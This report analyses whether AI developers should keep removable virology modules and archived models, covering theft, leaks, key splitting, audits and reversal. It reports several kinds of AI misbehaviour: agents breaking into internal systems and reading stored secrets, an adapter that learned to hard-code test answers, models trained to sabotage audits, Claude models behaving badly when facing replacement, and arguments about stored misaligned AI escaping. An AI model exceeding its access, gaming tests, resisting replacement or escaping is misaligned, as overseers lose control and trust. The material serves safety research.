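How much a model could work out for itself depends on the kind of knowledge. It can't deduce the year the World Health Organization was founded, and much of virology is similar because people learned it by running experiments. But when Ghosal and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model without certain articles, it could still predict some facts that had appeared only in those articles, apparently from related knowledge. Practical skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, seem easier to reconstruct from general biology than the properties of a particular virus. Finding security flaws depends even less on documents, so removing papers about known flaws would probably do little to prevent it.

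## What a stored copy adds to the harm of theft, leaks and reattachment

The harder it is to relearn a capability, the more a stored copy is worth to a thief. If a few hours of fine-tuning could restore a public model's virology capability, a thief would have little reason to steal the virology module. Filtering and well-built modules make relearning slow and expensive, so a developer who keeps such a module is storing a file that lets someone skip that work.

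The module's file can be small. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained, each module has 49.2 million parameters, or about 98 MB at two bytes each. The module is useless without the network it was trained alongside, because it only adjusts that network's output. A thief who has both needs only a little code to add the module's output back in every layer.

For a model of 100 billion parameters, a module of the same relative size would take up about 12 GB, compared with 200 GB for the model. One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave a company's network, and this protects a small module less than a whole model. At 1 MB per second, copying the whole model would take more than two days, but copying the module would take under three and a half hours.

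A stolen module may work even if the base model has since changed. REX's experts for Qwen3.5 still worked without further training after the cleanup altered the base. Those for Intern-S2 worked much less well, so a thief couldn't rely on this.

### Only the public model gets out

If someone obtains only the public model, storing the module adds no harm, because they have to retrain the model to recover the capability whether or not the module exists. The same is true of an archived checkpoint that stays in the archive.

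The forget data in the GRAM experiment were about 40 million tokens of virology, which would take up roughly 160 MB as plain text, more than the module itself. A thief who took these data would have to train a model on them, but could use any model, whereas the module works with only one. If the documents are published papers, stealing the collection mainly saves the thief the work of finding and sorting them.

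### A module leaks and its base is public

Storing the module does the most harm when the developer has released the base model openly. Anyone who has downloaded the base model can reattach a leaked module, so a single leak lets all of them restore the capability. The developer can't recall either file, and updating the public model doesn't help, because people still have the old version. The leak could also come years after the release.

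Someone with the leaked module doesn't have to collect virology papers and retrain the model on them. But if a checkpoint from before the removal has also leaked, using the module instead saves only some download time, because the checkpoint is a whole working model with much the same knowledge.

The experts that Jin and colleagues cut out of Qwen3.5 are an exception. Leaking them would add practically no harm, because the original Qwen3.5 is still public. A module is worth guarding only if no equally capable model is already public.

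A model can also leak from someone the developer shares it with. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them online about a week later. A developer that sends a full model to a vaccine laboratory relies on the laboratory's security as well as its own.

### A closed developer loses both parts

If the developer has never released the base, a thief has to steal it along with the module. Anyone who gets both has the full model, without the training that someone with only the base would need to restore the capability.

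A thief's chance of getting both the base model and the module depends on how the company runs them. GRAM is economical when one running model serves everyone, but the module is then on the same machines as the base model, so an intruder who copies one server's memory gets both. To keep them apart, the company would have to run separate servers for approved users and give up some of the savings.

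An archived checkpoint is more dangerous to a closed developer than the module is, because it works on its own. A company that stores its module securely but keeps its training checkpoints in ordinary storage leaves the more dangerous files less protected.

### The wrong configuration goes live

A public user could also get the virology module because of a bug in the software that sets the switches, or because someone put the user's account in the wrong group. Since a GRAM module can be partly on, even a slightly wrong setting would give away some of the capability.

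AI companies have made mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's coding platform briefly offered some customers a menu of unreleased models, and developers tried one of them before the menu disappeared, according to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*.

This sort of mistake gives the user temporary access to the module but not its weights. The company's filters and logs may still be working, and it can switch the module off once it notices. An attacker who was ready could still learn a lot in an afternoon without retraining the model. If the company had destroyed the module and kept a checkpoint in an archive, this mistake would be much less likely, because customers' requests never reach the archive.

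An intruder could also change the configuration on purpose. In November 2026 someone broke into a service run by Prime Intellect, which hosts open-weight models, and replaced one model with a public copy that had lost most of its tendency to refuse. According to Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the substitute answered customers for about 53 hours. On a test of harmful requests, refusals fell from 198 out of 240 to none, while scores on two capability benchmarks were unaffected.

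An intruder with that much control could probably switch on a module that was already loaded. But if the servers held only the public model, removing its refusals would not restore the missing virology knowledge. The company should be able to detect a switched-on module fairly easily by sending difficult virology questions to its own public service every few minutes and raising an alarm if the answers became too good.

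With Token Inoculation, the corresponding mistake is inserting the token for the wrong customer. Customers gain nothing by typing the token themselves. Lee and colleagues found that the model refused 97.3% of hazardous biology questions when the software left the token out of its vocabulary and split the typed version into ordinary pieces. The software that starts the model's reply is therefore the part to protect.

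### Insiders and later owners

An employee who manages the module may be able to copy it or switch it on in minutes, and encryption does little to stop someone who has the key. Retraining a large model in secret would be much harder for the same employee, because it takes many processors and colleagues might notice. A stored module therefore gives a lone insider an advantage, as does an old checkpoint if the insider can open it.

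AI agents can act as insiders too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own agents broke into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets. This is a good reason for a developer to keep a module's key off the network its agents use.

A later owner of the company gains less from the module because they would also have the base model, the training software, probably the forget data, and staff who know how to use them. A developer can add virology to a filtered model with comparatively little training, so destroying the module would only delay an owner determined to have the capability. Destroying it would matter more if the owner wanted extra revenue from an existing module but wouldn't pay for a new project.

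### Calculating the added risk

The risk that a stored module adds can be written as

added risk = P(module escapes) × P(thief has the base, if the module escapes) × (harm with the module − harm attainable anyway)

The last term assumes that the thief has the base model in both cases. "Harm attainable anyway" means the harm such a thief could do by retraining the base model to regain the capability or using another company's model.

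The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the module has a 1% chance of being stolen or leaked each year and the developer keeps it for ten years. The chance that this happens at some point is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Suppose also that misuse of the full model would cause 100 units of harm, and that a thief with only the base could cause 60.

| Situation (illustrative numbers) | Module escapes | Thief has the base | Extra harm | Added risk |
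| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | 9.6% | 100% | 40 | 3.8 |
| Closed, module on the same servers | 9.6% | 80% | 40 | 3.1 |
| Closed, module stored apart | 9.6% | 10% | 40 | 0.4 |
| Open release, similar model already public | 9.6% | 100% | 5 | 0.5 |

On these assumptions, separate storage reduces the added risk for a closed developer by seven-eighths. It doesn't reduce the risk for an open release, because anyone can already get the base model. The table probably understates the difference between open and closed releases, since a leaked module for an open model could reach anyone, while a thief who steals a closed model may keep it private.

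How long the developer keeps the module matters almost as much. If the open model's developer destroyed the module after two years, the chance of escape would be about 2%, and the added risk would be 0.8 instead of 3.8.

The last row depends on what other companies sell or release. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that a company called Abliteration launched a cheaper version of what it calls "unrestricted AI" in October 2026. The copy that the intruder installed at Prime Intellect was also publicly available. But a model that never refuses is still limited by its abilities. If the models behind such products are good at code and poor at virology, the products reduce the value of a stolen cybersecurity module more than that of a stolen virology module.

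The formula also applies to an old checkpoint. Suppose the developer of the open model destroys the module but keeps one checkpoint that contains the same knowledge and has the same 1% chance of escaping each year. The risk is still 3.8, the same as if the developer had kept the module and destroyed the checkpoint. If the developer keeps both in separate places, and thefts from the two places are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 18.2%, and the module adds 3.5 to the risk from the checkpoint. If both are in one vault and a thief would take everything, the module adds almost nothing to the risk.

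For the closed developer that stores the module separately from the base model, keeping the checkpoint is at least ten times as risky as keeping the module. The checkpoint adds at least 3.8 because it works on its own, while the module adds 0.4 because a thief would usually lack the base model it needs.

The extra harm of 40 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Tests of GRAM measured loss, and it isn't clear how to convert loss into the probability that someone makes a pathogen. The extra harm should be larger for a method that removes a capability thoroughly. REX's public models regained much of their hazardous biology after ordinary fine-tuning, so stolen experts would probably save an attacker less work than a stolen GRAM module.

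### How well companies protect their weights

The research institute RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, and one at the third can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The fourth level, SL4, is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers, and the fifth their highest-priority operations. RAND judged that companies could not yet reach the fifth level and would need help from national security agencies.

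Anthropic's plans for itself are less demanding than its recommendations for the industry. Its ASL-3 protections, which it described in a May 2025 report, are meant to protect weights from theft and make its models harder to misuse. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, Anthropic writes that safety would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It recommends this for all companies but does not commit to doing it alone.

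According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research organisation, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a company that kept them alone might fall behind less careful ones. Whatever the merits of that argument, someone deciding whether to store a virology module should assume that a capable state could steal it.

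OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for the company's unreleased weights, including encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and limits on outgoing data. Since a module is a set of weights, the same measures could protect it, even if the developer had released the base model.

Restricted models also leak through the people allowed to use them. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The reported access was to a running model, which a company can cut off. Anthropic could not have done that if the vendor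 had held the weights.

### Safeguards for a stored module

A module that nobody needs every day is fairly easy to protect. The developer can encrypt it, store it on a machine with no network connection, and divide the key among several people. One standard way to divide a key treats it as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis:

y = key + a · x

Here a is a random number, and each keyholder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. With a curve that has one more term, recovering the key takes any three keyholders instead of any two.

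Suppose there are five keyholders, any three can rebuild the key, and each has a 5% chance of losing their share to a thief. If those losses are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least three shares is about 0.12%. They won't be independent if all five people work in the same office and keep their shares on the same network. Giving some shares to a government agency or an outside institute would make the losses less correlated and prevent a later owner from opening the module alone.

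Dividing the key protects a module much less if a vaccine laboratory uses it every day. The server has to keep the module decrypted in memory while it runs, and an intruder or an administrator might copy it from there.

A deletion date limits how long these precautions have to work. On that date, the developer can delete the module by destroying every copy of the key, which also makes forgotten backups unreadable, as long as no unencrypted copy exists. With GRAM, a developer could do the same for training checkpoints by saving the module's parameters in a separate encrypted file each time. Destroying the key would then make the module unreadable in every checkpoint and leave the rest usable. A developer who overwrites virology in an ordinary model can't do this, because the knowledge in the old checkpoints is spread through all the weights.

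Logs can record who switched a module on and when, but an administrator might alter them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes processors that sign certificates stating exactly which code a machine is running. Public logs keep these certificates, where outside auditors can check them. If the certified code also recorded which modules were active, an auditor could confirm that the virology module was off for public users without reading anyone's prompts.

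The hardware doesn't solve every problem, though. Miller reports that OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, disconnected three of them after a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only on protected hardware of this kind. Logs also don't help once a thief has the module on another machine.

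Experiments with modules have tested only a small part of this. Jin and colleagues showed that a developer can remove experts, keep them and put them back, so separate storage is technically possible. Roland and colleagues tested switching modules on and off inside one model. Neither paper describes how to guard a module, but ordinary tools like encryption, divided keys and access logs should work on a file of weights as well as on any other file.

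### Compared with a developer who has no module

Supporters of storage can reply that a developer without modules is usually in a worse position. Most companies rely on refusals and filters, so every copy of the model they serve contains the virology knowledge, and anyone who steals a copy gets all of it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its model and approved virologists need only ten. If the company puts the module on those ten alone, the other 990 are no longer worth stealing for their virology. The company can protect ten copies much better than a thousand, though theft doesn't become a hundred times less likely, because a capable thief would aim for the ten. If the company instead loads the module on every copy and relies on a switch, it loses this advantage.

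The reply is a good argument against present practice, but it doesn't show that storing a module is safer than deleting it. It also assumes that having a removable module wouldn't change how the company behaves in other ways. The company may decide to release a base model it would otherwise have kept private, giving everyone the part that a thief would have had to steal. In the illustrative calculation, that decision alone raises the added risk of a separately stored module from 0.4 to 3.8.

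## What a stored copy offers for audits, later study and reversal

A developer has good reason to guard a virology module that a vaccine laboratory uses every week. If nobody uses the module, the case for keeping it depends on possible later uses. An auditor could compare the model with and without it, researchers could study what it learned, and the developer could put it back if removing it proved a mistake. An old checkpoint or the original training data would often serve these purposes too, so an unused module is worth keeping only if it offers something they don't.

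### Comparing the model with and without the module

Nearly every weight differs between two ordinary checkpoints, so an auditor comparing them will struggle to tell which change mattered. With a GRAM module, the auditor can turn the module on and off while holding everything else fixed. If the model can answer a virology question only when the module is on, the answer depends on the module.

A module might also seem important just because removing it breaks the network. When Roland and colleagues gradually turned modules up, general performance stayed flat for all four subjects, with both LoRA adapters and GRAM modules. This is fairly good evidence against that explanation.

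They also examined single sentences from virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. For every token they calculated

loss increase = tested model's loss − ordinary model's loss

With the virology module off, the increase was large on words such as "latency" and "viral" and close to zero on grammatical words. With the module on, the increase almost disappeared. The sentences were picked to illustrate the effect, so they add little evidence of their own. But an auditor could run the same calculation on thousands of sentences to find out which terms a module supplies.

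The same pattern appeared with MaxEnt, the unlearning method that fine-tuning mostly reversed. This test can give the same result for a model that never learned a word and one that suppresses it. So the comparison shows what the module contributes, but it can't establish that the shared weights contain no knowledge of the subject.

A large difference between "on" and "off" doesn't prove that the removal was thorough. Ghosal and colleagues trained versions of NULLs on a quarter of Wikipedia and varied how many neurons from the pool each article could use. Raising the number from 50 to 250 increased the average truth ratio from about 1 to about 5.8 with an article's neurons on, but had no consistent effect with them off. The difference grew because the model had memorised more, but the removal was no more complete.

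To judge what remains, an auditor needs the same yardstick as in the relearning tests, a model that never saw the material. Cloud and colleagues used one in their experiment with stories about trees. A company would rarely pay for a second full-size model just to have something to compare with, but it can attack the public model directly. Ghosal and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that made their model reproduce Harry Potter text, and calculated

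adversarial compression ratio = length of reproduced text ÷ length of shortest prompt that produces it

A high ratio means most of the text comes from the model rather than the prompt. With the books' neurons turned off, the ratio was about the same as for a model never trained on the books.

This kind of attack needs only the public model. The full model is still useful for checking the questions, because a question that even the full model gets wrong can't show whether the removal worked. But a checkpoint from before the removal would work just as well for this, and an auditor could also run the whole comparison before the developer deletes the module. Storage matters only for later audits, perhaps prompted by the invention of a better test.

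### Running the removed part by itself

If removing a part of a model stops a behaviour, the behaviour depends on that part, but the part might only trigger a habit stored elsewhere. Ward and colleagues therefore tracked their GRAFT model during training with both adapters, with only the retain adapter, and with only the forget adapter. They concluded that by the end of training the cheating was entirely in the forget adapter. Comparing the three configurations gives stronger evidence than removal alone, but all three included the frozen base model, which could already write code and occasionally cheated.

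Ghosal and colleagues suggest using the same kind of switch to trace a model's outputs to their sources. A developer could switch off one publisher's neurons and see which answers get worse, without retraining the model. They have not yet shown that this is reliable. It would also mislead when several publishers reported the same fact, because each would appear to have contributed nothing.

Researchers can also learn a good deal by comparing two ordinary checkpoints, without a removable module. The interpretability company Goodfire developed a way to exaggerate the difference between two versions of a model, which makes rare changes in behaviour easier to see. It tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, before and after a round of reinforcement learning. The earlier version refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the later one complied about once in a hundred.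 A developer may be able to spot such a problem before paying for the full run by exaggerating the small changes from the first steps of training.

### How a bad habit spreads

The best example of learning something from a removable part comes from Ward and colleagues' number-puzzle model, which carried its cheating over to other programming problems. These were exercises from the LeetCode collection, in a format much like the puzzle's. The table compares the GRAFT model with models trained in other ways. "Hard-coded" means the model wrote the expected results directly into the program.

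| Version of the model | Hard-coded answers | All cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.8% | 11.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 30.8% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary training, no protection | 31.2% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary training, flagged cheating penalised | 28.8% | 39.3% |

Since the number puzzle doesn't allow hard-coding, the GRAFT model had learned something broader than the trick it practised. But the model with no protection hard-coded answers just as often, so anyone with an ordinary checkpoint of that model could have discovered this too.

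The third row shows the adapter's own contribution. Removing it took hard-coding back to its original level, so the new trick depended on the same small set of parameters as the old one. A checkpoint can't show this dependence directly. However, Ward and colleagues didn't run the forget adapter alone on these problems, so it isn't clear whether it would have produced the cheating without the retain adapter.

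The cheating also carried over only to similar settings. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the full model cheated on 8.7% of attempts, compared with 1.4% before training. Ward and colleagues also tried five prompts that looked less like the training prompts. Hard-coding persisted with one of them, which let the model see the tests but not edit them. With the other four, cheating stayed within about two percentage points of the original model's rate. Removing the adapter in those four cases lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points, so the adapter evidently held some useful skill along with the cheating.

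### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers could also use a stored cheating adapter to test detectors, by running a detector on the same model with the adapter on and off and checking whether its results differ. Nobody seems to have tried this yet, and researchers can already get test cases by deliberately training a model to misbehave.

Anthropic used three models deliberately trained to sabotage to check the audit it runs before releasing a model. Its automated auditor identified only one, and a person found the other two by reading the transcripts it had scored as most concerning. OpenAI studied models that had become broadly malicious after narrow fine-tuning and found patterns of internal activity that distinguished them from well-behaved models. It proposed using these patterns as an early warning.

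Purpose-trained models let researchers choose what to hide and how well to hide it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours, excludes easy cases because a model that reveals its behaviour when asked is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it. This limits the forget adapter as a test case, because GRAFT never penalises cheating in the attempts that train the adapter, so its training does not encourage concealment. A detector that catches it might still miss a model that learned to evade a monitor.

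The adapter has an advantage over a model deliberately trained to cheat because its cheating arose from real reinforcement learning, not from someone's idea of what cheating looks like. A deliberately trained model can't replace the adapter for studying what a particular training run taught a particular model.

Retraining isn't a perfect substitute for a stored copy. Across Ward and colleagues' eight GRAFT runs, the full models' cheating rate on LeetCode averaged 39.6%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A developer who deleted the adapter and repeated the training could get one that generalised quite differently. This matters much less for virology, where a new module trained on the same papers should contain most of the same facts.

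### Keeping misbehaving models as evidence

Some researchers want developers to preserve any model that has done something alarming. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* points out that one bad action doesn't prove a model is misaligned, since it may have acted for a harmless reason. According to the post, closer investigation of such cases, which it calls model forensics, has mostly turned up benign explanations. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that a company spend the first six hours securing logs and recording exactly which model versions were involved, before anyone settles on an explanation.

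Investigators in such a case need the exact model that acted, with whatever modules it was using. A module on its own would be of little use. If the released model misbehaved after its forget adapter was removed, the adapter might help explain what happened during training, but the released model would be the main evidence.

*Do not delete your misaligned AGI* makes a more speculative argument for storing misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Some misaligned systems might have goals that take few resources to satisfy. If developers always store such systems, they can reward them later for cooperating with researchers, whereas a system that expects deletion has more reason to deceive its developers or escape. The post concedes that its assumptions are probably not all true, but argues that storage costs so little that developers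 should do it anyway.

One reader objected that a stored copy makes escape easier, because the system could build a smaller agent that takes over and then releases the original. Whichever side is right, the argument is about whole systems that can plan, so it gives little reason to keep an adapter that contains a habit of writing fake tests.

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues against a general policy of keeping models. He imagines a company discovering after release that its model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be "unacceptably reckless", since someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader suggested keeping such a model offline for study and deleting it on a fixed date. Another compared it to the remaining vials of smallpox, and the reply agreed that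 this might sometimes make sense.

A removable module would answer Häggström only if the company had foreseen the danger and labelled the relevant data before training. The company could then destroy the dangerous part and preserve the rest. In his example, nobody expected the capability, so no module would contain it.

### Putting the capability back

A developer might want to restore a model's virology capability if the rules change, if a new laboratory earns the developer's trust, or if the removal also erased something that should have stayed.

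The developer can switch on a stored module for the new laboratory without training anything, and it has already tested the full model. Without the module, the developer could train a new adapter on its virology papers and test the result, which is affordable but takes time. That delay could matter in an outbreak, when a laboratory might need help the same day.

The module is much less useful for correcting a mistake. For example, if the module absorbed too much ordinary medicine, the public model might be bad at explaining vaccines to medical students. Turning the module on would restore the medicine together with the hazardous virology, and turning it on partway would presumably restore some of each. To restore only the medicine, the developer would have to sort the training data again and train the shared weights on the harmless part, which requires the data but not the module.

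A developer could also set a policy that puts too little in the module. Keeping the module doesn't help with that mistake.

### How long a module keeps working

A module is made for one set of shared weights, and developers keep changing those weights. The best evidence on how quickly this becomes a problem comes from LoRA adapters. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, fine-tuned an adapter on Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the base model further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. After each stage, the updated model with the old adapter attached scored lower on MMLU than the original model with the adapter, but higher than the updated model without it.

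The decline didn't depend only on the amount of further training. The adapter worked best after the fourth stage, possibly because that stage used news, which is closer to the model's original training data. A developer therefore can't predict from the number of training steps alone when a module will stop working, and has to test it after every update.

Adjusting an old adapter can help a great deal. Xu and colleagues combined it with the change in the base model:

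starting adapter = α × change in base model + β × old adapter

They converted the change into the adapter's format first. In another experiment, on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, accuracy rose from 35.6% with α and β both at 1 to 77.2% with α at 0.6 and β at 1.9. Their full method then fine-tunes the adapter, penalising large moves from this starting point at first and relaxing the penalty later. It restored adapters to a usable standard up to 8.9 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

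That saving is greatest for a company with thousands of adapters. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining a typical adapter takes about four hours on one processor, so retraining 2,000 would take about 8,000 processor-hours. A developer with four modules has far less to gain, even if each module takes much longer to train than a typical adapter. Fine-tuning an old module also requires suitable data, so a developer maintaining a virology module has to keep virology papers too.

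Later training might affect GRAM modules differently from LoRA adapters, because GRAM modules develop together with the shared weights during pretraining. Nobody has tested them after later stages such as instruction tuning. REX's experts for Intern-S2 lost much of their usefulness after a single light round of unlearning.

When a company replaces the base model, the old module usually stops working. *Heirloom* (2026) describes phone upgrades in which the new model has fewer layers, a different kind of attention in most of them, and a differently numbered vocabulary, so the old adapter can't be attached. Matching dimensions wouldn't be enough. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) notes that separately pretrained models may represent things in incompatible internal coordinates.

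*Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a way around this. It aligns the main directions in the two models' weights and translates the adapter from one to the other, without data or further training. *Cross-LoRA* reports that this works between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. If it also worked for a virology module, the module would stay useful for longer, but it would also be more useful to a thief, who could attach it to a different model. In *Heirloom*, the new model instead learns from the old one with its adapter attached. For a virology module, that would mean archiving the old base model as well.

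### Archives of whole models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Preserving the weights means the company isn't "irreversibly closing any doors". Anthropic gave several reasons for wanting to soften the effects of retiring models: some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users value particular models, and researchers still have a lot to learn from old ones. Most speculatively, it wrote, retirement might matter to the models' own welfare.

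Those reasons concern whole models and don't easily apply to a module that holds facts about viruses. It also isn't clear whether, under the promise, a full model would count as publicly released if a developer that uses modules served it only to vetted laboratories. A company that wants to be free to destroy a virology module would do well to settle this before making a similar promise.

Researchers studying a retired system have little need for a separately stored module if the full model has been archived. The archive already contains the working module and the exact weights it was made for, and researchers can switch the module off for comparison if they know which parameters belong to it. Storing the module separately helps mainly with security and with enabling the capability for chosen users while the base model is still in service.

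Preserving weights doesn't give outside researchers access to them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models they were using for comparative studies. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. Anthropic kept the model available afterwards, but The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reports that the company made no such commitment for future models. Running many models is expensive, and Anthropic says the cost grows roughly in proportion to their number.

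The LessWrong post *Proof of retention* estimates that storing a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with backup copies. A module's smaller size therefore saves very little money. The same post warns that a company could quietly delete a retired model without outsiders knowing. A promise to delete a module is even harder for outsiders to check, because a company can prove it still has a file by producing it but can't easily prove that no copy is left.
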